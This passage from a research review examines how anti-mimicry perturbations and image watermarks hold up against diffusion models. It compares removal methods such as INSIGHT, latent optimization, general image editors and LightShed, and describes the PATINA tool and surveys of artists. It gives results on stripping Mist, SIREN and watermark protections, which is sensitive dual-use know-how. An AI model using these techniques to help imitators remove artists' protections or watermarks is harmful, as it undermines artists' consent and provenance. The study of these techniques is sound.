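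The linear classifier from earlier shows how randomness weakens a perturbation. If half of the pixel values change in random directions instead of the computed ones, their contributions mostly cancel, and the total shift falls from 11.8 to about 5.9. The artist then has to double the perturbation budget to restore it. A tool could vary its output with less loss of strength by starting projected gradient descent from a secret random point, since Mądry and colleagues found that different starting points lead to very different perturbations that work about equally well. But an imitator can run the tool many times on the same picture and train on the variations too.

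### Cleaning without training pairs

INSIGHT, a method from 2024, starts with a photo of the protected picture. The photo records what a person sees, because the perturbation is mostly too faint to notice. As Pleimling and colleagues describe it, the program then adjusts the protected picture until the generator's image encoder and denoiser respond to it much as they do to the photo. The imitator does not need the unprotected original or the protection tool.

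Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, repair the latent instead of the picture, which is enough for an imitator because the denoiser trains on latents. They found that a protected picture's latent doesn't accurately describe even the protected picture, a mismatch that IMPRESS also exploits. Their first stage adjusts the latent to match the picture again and to have a low denoising loss, which suppresses fine noise. The second stage compares the decoded latent with the picture, pixel by pixel, to recover the broader structure. The method requires full access to the generator but no knowledge of the protection, and they report that it outperformed DiffPure, GrIDPure and IMPRESS.

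### Asking an ordinary editor to remove the noise

All of these methods take some expertise to build. Pleimling and colleagues tested whether an imitator without that expertise could still remove the protection. They gave protected pictures to general image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a written instruction, and asked them to remove the noise. They used four open models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. They also tested the image generator of GPT-4o, a commercial model, on smaller sets of pictures. None of the models was trained on protected images.

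The paper contains eight case studies on six protection schemes, but only Mist is meant to prevent style mimicry. UnGANable protects photos of faces from manipulation with an older type of generator. PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring are watermarks, which let someone identify a picture later. SIREN adds a pattern that a personalized model learns and reproduces, so an artist can prove that somebody trained on the pictures. The six schemes do not include Glaze or Nightshade.

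The table shows the results for four schemes. For UnGANable, a higher number means more successful removal. For the others, a lower number does.

| Treatment | UnGANable: faces that match the person | PRC: watermark detected | VINE: watermark detected | SIREN: training detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DiffPure | 48.3% | 28.0% | 99.1% | 10.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63.3% | 87.8% | 98.6% | 14.7% |
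| SDXL | 63.7% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 77.8% | 26.2% | 81.7% | 0.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 76.1% | 25.8% | 87.8% | 1.6% |

These figures are for the best of eight instructions in each case study. The choice of instruction made a moderate difference for UnGANable, where Stable Diffusion 3's success rate ranged from 63% to 78%.

The editors remove perturbations for much the same reasons as the purification methods in the previous section, and the editing instruction often matters little. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 did nearly as well without an instruction as with one on the two watermarks and on SIREN. FLUX.1 depended more on the instruction, and without one it left SIREN's pattern detectable 47.2% of the time.

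In one experiment, training a model on a protection tool's output helped it remove the protection, but switching to a newer general model helped more. Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on 5,000 pairs of original and protected faces, which raised its success against UnGANable from 63.7% to 69.7%. Stable Diffusion 3 reached 77.8% without this fine-tuning.

### The result on Van Gogh

The test closest to style mimicry used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. Pleimling and colleagues cleaned the paintings with INSIGHT or FLUX.1, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them with DreamBooth, and generated 1,000 pictures for each condition. They then used CLIP to classify each picture into one of 40 styles, counting Post-Impressionism as correct.

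| Treatment of the protected paintings | Right style in top three | Right style first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| INSIGHT | 48.2% | 0.7% |
| FLUX.1 | 74.6% | 4.1% |

FLUX.1 clearly did better than INSIGHT, and both removed much of the protection by the top-three measure. It is less certain how close the imitations came to full success. CLIP ranked the right style first for only 4.1% of them, and the comparison includes no imitations from unprotected paintings, which might also have scored below 100%. Post-Impressionism is also much broader than Van Gogh's own style, and the base model already knew his work. Nineteen paintings by one artist can't show how the method would do on a living artist's portfolio. Pleimling and colleagues asked INSIGHT's developers, who couldn't provide a larger set.

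Cleaning also changed the paintings considerably. Their structural similarity to the originals was 0.81 with Mist's perturbation and 0.43 after FLUX.1 redrew them. FLUX.1 therefore probably produced some of the brushwork itself, and a CLIP label that names only an art movement would hardly reflect this.

### Whether LightShed fails on Mist

Pleimling and colleagues also compared their method with LightShed and noisy upscaling, and concluded that LightShed does not effectively remove Mist's protection. This seems to contradict Foerster and colleagues, who report that LightShed removes perturbations added by several tools.

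The comparison used 100 photographs of cats instead of art. Pleimling and colleagues protected the photos with Mist, cleaned them with each method and used textual inversion to learn the concept from groups of five. Fifteen participants then compared the generated cats with cats generated from unprotected photos. Each method had 20 pairs, and three people judged every pair. The share of pairs in which the majority found the cat from unprotected photos more realistic was:

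- 18% when GPT-4o had cleaned the photos
- 30% with FLUX.1
- 44% with Mist's protection left in place
- 85% with noisy upscaling
- 90% with LightShed

The small sample can't explain LightShed's poor result. If people had no real preference, 17 or more of 20 pairs would go the same way only about 0.1% of the time. Photos that nobody had cleaned scored 44%, so LightShed should have scored close to that if it had simply left Mist's perturbation in place. Mist made the generated cats noisier in every pair, but not significantly less realistic or less like cats. LightShed's cats were also noisier than the clean ones, so some of the perturbation may have survived, but the loss of realism must come mostly from LightShed's processing.

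The set-up may have caused some of that damage. The photos were only 256 pixels wide, and Pleimling and colleagues reduced LightShed's output from its usual 512 pixels to match. Before FLUX.1 and GPT-4o cleaned a photo, a separate model enlarged it to 512 pixels, and upscaling models can themselves remove noise. Noisy upscaling also did badly here, although it was the best method in Hönig and colleagues' study, which used art and full fine-tuning.

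The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. LightShed's most precise result is its detection rate for Nightshade, and Pleimling and colleagues didn't test detection in their cat study because they set the program to treat every photo as protected. Their study shows that subtracting an estimated perturbation can spoil small photographs, which an imitator would have to check for. It provides little evidence about how well either method preserves an artist's style.

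A majority preferred the cats from photos cleaned by GPT-4o to those from the unprotected photos, so the editor must have improved the photos beyond removing the perturbation. In a second study with six participants, GPT-4o's cats also beat those from LightShed and noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of the pairs on every measure of how well they fitted the description. Sharper, more typical features help when the goal is a convincing cat, but the same kind of improvement to art could replace the irregularities that make a style recognizable. No artists judged imitations from art that GPT-4o had cleaned.

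### Attempts to resist the editors

A protection could in principle account for the editor in advance. In ordinary use, UnGANable looks for a perturbation that moves the features F of a face as far as possible from the original's. Pleimling and colleagues put an editor D into the calculation:

maximize the distance between F(D(x + δ)) and F(x)

They tried this with SDXL as the editor on 17 faces that their method had already unprotected, and the method still succeeded on 14. The value the search was maximizing stopped rising after about four steps. They also trained SIREN with FLUX.1 in the loop, but the editor still reduced the detection rate from 99.1% to 0.0%.

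The two failures show that a straightforward version of the idea doesn't work, but a resistant perturbation may still exist that the search failed to find. Neither experiment tested a protection against style mimicry, though Zhao, Duan and colleagues had a similar failure when they computed such a protection through DiffPure.

Perturbations made of broad, gradual changes may be more durable, since regeneration mostly replaces fine detail. VINE's watermark uses these low-frequency changes, and it survived the editors better than any other scheme in the table. But much of the pattern lay near the picture's edges, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture reduced detection to 6.6%.

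*BlurGuard* (2025) applies the same principle to protection against editing. It withstood seven purification methods, even when the test counted only the most successful method for each picture. Purification sometimes strengthened the protection, apparently because removing fine detail moved the picture further from the original. The tests covered only edits to single pictures, so they don't show whether a model fine-tuned on the purified pictures would learn the style. People easily notice broad changes in smooth areas, which limits how strong such a perturbation can be.

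### What changes as editors improve

Pleimling and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger and more advanced models remove more of a perturbation. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest and smallest of the four open editors, was the weakest on every scheme in the table. But SDXL removed more than FLUX.1 on three of the four schemes, with about half as many weights. FLUX.1 changed the pictures less. After it removed SIREN's pattern, the pictures had an LPIPS distance of 0.050 from the originals, compared with 0.136 for SDXL. An imitator who needs the brushwork may care more about this than about removing the last traces of a perturbation.

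The makers of Glaze argue that removing a perturbation also removes part of the style. That argument weakens as image editors get better at preserving the picture, and the editors in these tests are already old. Companies improve editors for ordinary customers, so imitators get better removal tools even if nobody works on removal.

Removal also takes little effort. The GPT-4o portion of all the experiments cost about $73. *PREEMPT* (2026) tested protections under sequences of edits and found that most of the protection is lost in the first edit that changes the picture's content, so an imitator may not need many edits.

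Redrawing every picture with a general editor would be expensive for a company that collects hundreds of millions of them, so a small detector like LightShed is the more practical threat at that scale. An individual imitator has only a few dozen pictures to clean and can check each result by eye, so a general editor is enough.

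## How protection varies between artworks, and whether partial protection is worth using

An artist who protects a picture usually can't tell whether the protection will work. To find out, they would have to fine-tune a generator on the protected picture and look at the imitations, which takes more computation than applying the protection. A tool's average success rate is little help, because the tool may work on most pictures and still fail on theirs. Hönig and colleagues found that protection varied widely among the ten artists in their study, and criticized the tools for giving artists no way to check how vulnerable they are.

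Kang and colleagues measured this variation in a larger study in November 2026. They used 300 artworks: 200 paintings from WikiArt and 50 images each from StyleBench and OmniStyle, two collections made for research on style. They protected every artwork with six methods, including AdvDM, PhotoGuard and ACE, at nine budgets up to 18/255. This gave 54 protected versions of each artwork, and they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA on each version separately. The protection score of a version is

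s = (S₀ − Sₚ) / (S₀ − S_b)

where S₀ is the average style similarity between the artwork and imitations from a model trained on the unprotected original, Sₚ is the same for a model trained on the protected version, and S_b is the same for the base model, which had not been fine-tuned on either. A score of 0 means that the protection made no difference, and 1 means that the fine-tuned model imitated the artwork no better than the base model did. If the three similarities are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.5.

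The main measure of similarity was CSD, a network trained on images with style labels. At a budget with an average LPIPS of about 0.10, the standard deviation of the score was 0.230 between artworks and 0.121 between repeated training runs on the same artwork. The spread between artworks was larger than the spread between runs for every method, budget and measure in the study. Two artworks with similar texture and equally visible perturbations scored 0.95 and 0.02 with the same method.

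Hönig and colleagues found that artists sometimes seem well protected only because the generator copies their style badly even without protection. This doesn't explain the new results, because the score accounts for how much the model learned from the original, and the artworks the model learned least from were never the easiest group to protect.

An artwork that was hard to protect with some methods was usually hard to protect with the others too. One common factor accounted for about half of the variation between artworks, so switching tools often won't help when an artwork is hard to protect.

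### Predicting protection before posting

Because difficulty is largely shared, a short test with one method says something about all of them. Kang and colleagues use this in a program called PATINA, which works as follows:

1. Measure the artwork's texture, colours and spatial frequencies, and how the generator's encoder and denoiser respond to it.
2. Protect the artwork provisionally with 50 steps of AdvDM at 8/255. Record how the optimization went and how the generator responds to the result.
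3. Use a set of small decision trees, trained on the measured scores of other artworks, to predict the score for all 54 combinations of method and budget.
4. Choose the weakest budget whose predicted score is high enough. If no combination reaches the required score, warn the artist.

One of the most informative checks in step 2 is to lightly edit the protected picture with the generator and see whether the style survives. Editing and fine-tuning both run the denoiser on noisy versions of the picture, so the edit shows roughly what fine-tuning would learn, with little computation.

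To set a threshold, five people looked at imitations and picked the CSD score at which about half the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. The median choice was 0.40, and individual choices ranged from 0.35 to 0.60. The table compares four ways of choosing the protection on 100 test artworks. The first two columns of results show how many artworks scored below 0.40 when the average LPIPS was 0.15. The hardest quarter contains the artworks that needed the strongest protection.

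| How the protection is chosen | Below threshold, all artworks | Below threshold, hardest quarter | LPIPS at which 90% pass | Cost, in fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method and budget for all | 17.8% | 48.4% | 0.225 | 0 |
| Same visibility limit for all | 7.6% | 9.9% | 0.135 | 0.67 to 2.67 |
| PATINA | 3.8% | 3.0% | 0.110 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuning on all 54 versions | 1.4% | 3.5% | 0.077 | 71.7 |

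Much of the improvement comes from limiting how visible the perturbation is instead of how much each pixel can change. Glaze already does this, so its protection may vary less between artworks than the first row suggests, but Kang and colleagues didn't test it. PATINA also kept its advantage when its choices were scored with a different style measure, with 88.9% of the artworks passing, compared with 77.8% for a single setting.

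Passing the threshold is a weak guarantee, however. An imitator copying an artwork exactly at the threshold gets a usable picture about half the time. If they generate five pictures, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. Kang and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, at which about 80% of the imitations fail. With an average LPIPS of 0.20, PATINA left 22.8% of the artworks below this stricter threshold, and a single setting left 34.5%.

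Someone who can copy a style from one picture needs only one badly protected picture. If each picture independently has a 17.8% chance of falling below the threshold, a portfolio of 20 almost certainly contains at least one that does. If the chance per picture is 3.8%, the portfolio still has a 54% chance of containing one. Pictures by the same artist are probably similar in difficulty, which would lower both portfolio estimates. When Kang and colleagues trained on four or five pictures by one artist together, 25.4% of the portfolios fell below the threshold with a single setting and 14.8% with PATINA.

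### Visible changes and difficult art

With one setting for all artworks, the perturbation was more than twice as visible on the half that was easier to protect (an LPIPS of 0.207) as on the harder half (0.093), even though the easier half needed less protection. Texture partly explains this, because perturbations stand out on smooth surfaces and smooth pictures are also easier to protect. The average CSD score was 0.17 lower for the quarter of artworks with the most complex texture than for the quarter with the simplest.

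Images from OmniStyle were the hardest to protect, with an average score of 0.478, compared with 0.567 for the WikiArt paintings. Kang and colleagues suspect this is partly because OmniStyle contains more flat designs and modern digital art. The gap hardly changed when they corrected for texture, so texture can't explain it. If the pattern holds beyond these 50 images, working illustrators get less protection than the tests on old paintings imply.

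Perturbations are also easiest to remove from smooth pictures in flat colours, according to Glaze's developers, so a cartoon may be well protected only from an imitator who trains on it without removing the perturbation first.

Artists may not accept the perturbation budgets that hard-to-protect pictures need. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, over 88% of artists said they wanted to use Glaze, but only about a third would post a picture protected at an LPIPS of 0.2. PATINA needed an average of 0.110 for 90% of the artworks to pass, more than twice Glaze's default budget of 0.05. Some artworks were changed much more than the average. When PATINA's average was 0.15, one artwork in ten was above 0.237, and the most visible perturbation reached 0.394. Limiting every artwork to 0.20 still left only 4.2% below the threshold, so a tool could offer such a limit with little loss of protection.

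### What remains after purification

PATINA can account for a purification method it was trained on. After JPEG compression, 82.4% of artworks passed the threshold with PATINA, compared with 79.0% with a single setting, at an average LPIPS of 0.20.

Noisy upscaling removed much more of the protection. Even with a perturbation budget of 18/255, the best single method kept only 54.0% of the artworks above the threshold, and choosing the method separately for each artwork gave almost the same share. Few artists would accept this budget anyway, since even 6/255 gave an average LPIPS of 0.14 in the same test.

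PATINA's warnings are more useful here than its choice of method. It warned that 48% of the artworks would fail whatever the method. Two-thirds of these failed, compared with 26% of the artworks without a warning. An artist can therefore learn which pictures are at higher risk, which partly answers the complaint that protection fails without the artist knowing. But the warning covers only the kinds of fine-tuning and purification that the program accounts for. Kang and colleagues also leave open whether an artwork that is hard to protect with one method designed for newer transformer-based generators is also hard to protect with other such methods.

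### The dispute over imperfect tools

Hönig and colleagues argue that artists who don't notice a tool has failed may think it is safe to post their work, and end up worse off than if they had used no tool and been cautious. The tool also makes their pictures look worse.

Glaze's makers reply that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are valuable even though none of them is future-proof. They say that artists are being harmed every day, and that most understand they will need to keep updating their tools and protecting their pictures again. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* describes the harm to Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator of book covers and video games. Several potential clients left her waiting list and used generated images instead, often ones that resembled her own style.

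The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Glaze's makers summarize their critics' view as saying that imperfect protection is worse than none. The critics' paper makes a narrower claim, that artists can end up worse off if they take more risks because they trust the tool. Whether they end up worse off depends on how much the tool helps and how much their behaviour changes.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that protection prevents a fraction b of successful imitations, that using it leads an artist to post 1 + g times as many pictures, and that imitations grow in proportion to the number of pictures. The artist then suffers fewer imitations as long as

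(1 + g)(1 − b) < 1, which means g < b / (1 − b)

Suppose imitations increase in proportion to how much an artist posts. If protection prevents half of them, the artist can post up to twice as much before losing the benefit. If it prevents a tenth, posting 11% more cancels the benefit. The assumption is rough, because a few pictures are enough to copy a style. As with the face tools, the warning about false security therefore applies mainly to artists who would otherwise have kept their work offline. The calculation also leaves out what artists gain from posting, such as customers.

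The comparison with spam filters is only partly apt. When a filter misses a message, the user sees it in the inbox, whereas an artist learns that a protection has failed only by coming across the imitations. An updated filter also catches new spam, but, as Hönig and colleagues point out, an updated Glaze can't protect a picture that somebody has already downloaded. The comparison works better for the population as a whole, because both tools are useful if most of the people they are meant to stop don't work around them.

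### How many imitators remove the protection

Nobody seems to have counted how many imitators purify pictures before training on them, but some indirect evidence exists about which generators they use. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) examined models on Civitai, a large site for sharing LoRA files, and found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base model. Many hobbyists were therefore using the family of generators that most protections are computed on. But the most frequent categories on the site included celebrities, games and cartoons, so many of these models probably don't copy an individual artist.

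An imitator also finds out much sooner than the artist whether a protection worked. If the first results look wrong, they can search for a remedy such as noisy upscaling, which requires only freely available software. Whether they take the trouble probably depends on what they want. Someone determined to copy a particular artist has a reason to purify the pictures, but someone who just wants an attractive style can switch to an artist who uses no protection, which helps the first artist and harms the second.

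### Whether companies filter protected pictures

LightShed showed that a company could recognize nearly all pictures protected with Nightshade, but not that any company does so. If a company discarded the pictures it recognized, artists who wanted to keep their work out of the training data would get what they wanted. But the company could also clean the pictures and train on them, and then the protection would do little more than raise the company's costs.

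Artists who mainly fear large-scale collection can also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from their websites. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested crawlers on their own sites and found that most large AI companies obeyed the file, with ByteDance a notable exception. However, 59% of the 203 artists they surveyed had never heard of it, and many artists can't edit it. More than 78% of 1,182 artists' websites were hosted by one of eight services, and only the paid version of one service let artists edit the file freely. Squarespace offers a simple switch for disallowing AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists' sites hosted there had turned it on. The file also doesn't stop people from saving pictures by hand.

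### What artists do

In the same survey, 83% of the artists had taken some action because of AI-generated art. Of these, 71% had used Glaze, or about 120 of the 203 artists surveyed. Other common responses were to share less work or post it at lower resolution, and some artists moved to platforms they considered safer. This is some evidence that artists don't generally respond to the tools by posting freely, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether the people who used Glaze were the ones who shared less. The survey probably overstates how common Glaze is, because the researchers recruited through artists' professional networks, two of them also work on Glaze, and the questionnaire listed Glaze as an answer option.

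The artists' views on robots.txt suggest that many would knowingly use imperfect measures. Among those who had not heard of the file, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it, yet 75% said they would probably adopt it. But they had just read an explanation that some companies may ignore the file. An artist who has read only that Glaze works may judge its risks less accurately.

*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) provides evidence from behaviour instead of surveys. In 2020, the stock photo site Unsplash released 25,000 images as a dataset for AI research and commercial use. Contributors whose work was included left the site at a higher rate than usual, and uploads slowed substantially. Some creators evidently withhold work when others train on it, so a tool that reassures them could lead them to post more. But the study didn't involve a protection tool, and stock photographers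 may behave differently from illustrators. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) also warns against linking artists' choices to the release of particular tools without a thorough statistical analysis.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports that 54% of the 378 professional artists surveyed said generative AI had reduced their income. The sample may overrepresent people with strong negative views, but the result shows why many artists would try even weak protection. Jiang and colleagues also note that there is still little research on how artists use Glaze and Nightshade.

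Download figures show strong interest but can't fill this gap. According to The Week's article *Nightshade*, people downloaded the Nightshade tool more than 250,000 times in its first five days. One person may download a tool several times, and download figures don't show how many pictures anyone protected. They also leave out artists who use WebGlaze, a free online version of Glaze. The University of Chicago introduced it in August 2023 after learning that many artists work on phones or tablets and few own a powerful graphics card.

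Whether artists can keep up by updating their tools also depends on how often useful updates appear. In November 2026, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* listed version 2.2 for Windows as the newest release and mentioned only its support for newer Nvidia graphics cards. The last version it announced as resisting a new removal method was 2.1, released in 2024, before LightShed and the tests with general image editors. Version 2.2 may include unannounced improvements, but artists have no published test of it to rely on.
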